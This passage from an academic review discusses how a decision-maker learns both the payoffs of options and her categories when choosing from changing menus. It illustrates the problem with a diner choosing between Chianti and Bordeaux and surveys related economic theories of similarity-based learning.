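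Researchers also disagree about whether generalisation partly reflects errors of perception. Someone may respond to two stimuli in the same way because she judges them similar or because she cannot tell them apart. Lee and Schlegelmilch (2025) reanalysed one set of data and argued that a similarity-based rule explains it better than perception does. Yu, Verheyen and Zaman (2025) reply in *Beyond Dichotomies in Generalization Research* that this reanalysis contains flaws and inconsistencies.

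### Revising categories while choosing

The diner learns nothing about the bottles she does not order, and the classification experiments lack this feature. With two categories, a participant who hears that her answer was wrong also knows the right one, and her answer does not affect which object comes next. In the paired comparisons, participants learned which option was better whichever one they chose.

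Each theory likewise addresses only part of the problem. Jehiel and Satpathy study a learner whose choices determine the evidence she sees. They prove when her valuations settle and when they cycle, but she always attends to the same attributes and never changes her categories. The learners in Argenziano and Gilboa's model and in Peski's discover what is similar, but their forecasts do not affect what they observe. Jehiel and Weber let players' groupings and behaviour affect each other in games, but their main results concern steady states.

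Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue in *Learning What is Similar* that a precedent changes people's beliefs partly by changing which past cases they consider relevant. They use this to explain which of several equilibria a group reaches. Their problem resembles that of one person learning the payoffs of options on changing menus, because the learners revise similarity and their actions become later precedents, but their learners face a coordination problem.

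None of these works contains a convergence theorem for someone who chooses from changing menus, observes only the payoff of the option she chose, and uses those payoffs to revise both her valuations and her categories. Such a theorem would establish when her categories settle, when she keeps revising them forever, and whether early luck affects which ones she ends up with.

A natural first step is to separate the two kinds of learning in time. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that people make forecasts continuously but revise their similarity function only rarely. The diner's valuations could then settle before each change of categories. But with three or more categories, the valuations may cycle instead, which would leave her no stable record for judging the categories.

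Her choices can also hide the reason to revise her categories. Suppose wine from single-region lists is worth 0 to her and she has locked in to Chianti. She then orders Bordeaux almost only when the list has no Chianti, so nearly every Bordeaux she drinks yields 0. A rule that splits a category when its payoffs vary would not split Bordeaux, because she rarely orders the bottles with different payoffs.

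Chianti gives her a payoff of 1 on shared lists and 0 elsewhere, so she might start keeping separate records for shared lists in general. She then needs a starting value for Bordeaux on those lists, where she has almost no experience with it. If she carries over the old 0, she will go on ordering Chianti almost every time. If she starts from 1, the usual payoff on shared lists, she will order Bordeaux half the time at first and soon find that it is worth 2.

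A good split may also not last. Suppose wine from single-region lists is instead worth 11/3, and separate records have taught her to order Bordeaux from shared lists. If old experiences fade, the only Chianti she remembers will eventually be from Chianti-only lists. A separate record for Chianti on shared lists then no longer improves her forecasts, so she may drop it to save effort. If she does, she values all Chianti at 11/3, orders it from a shared list and gets 1, which gives her a reason to split the category again. Whether she repeats this cycle forever depends on how quickly she forgets and how often she reconsiders her categories.
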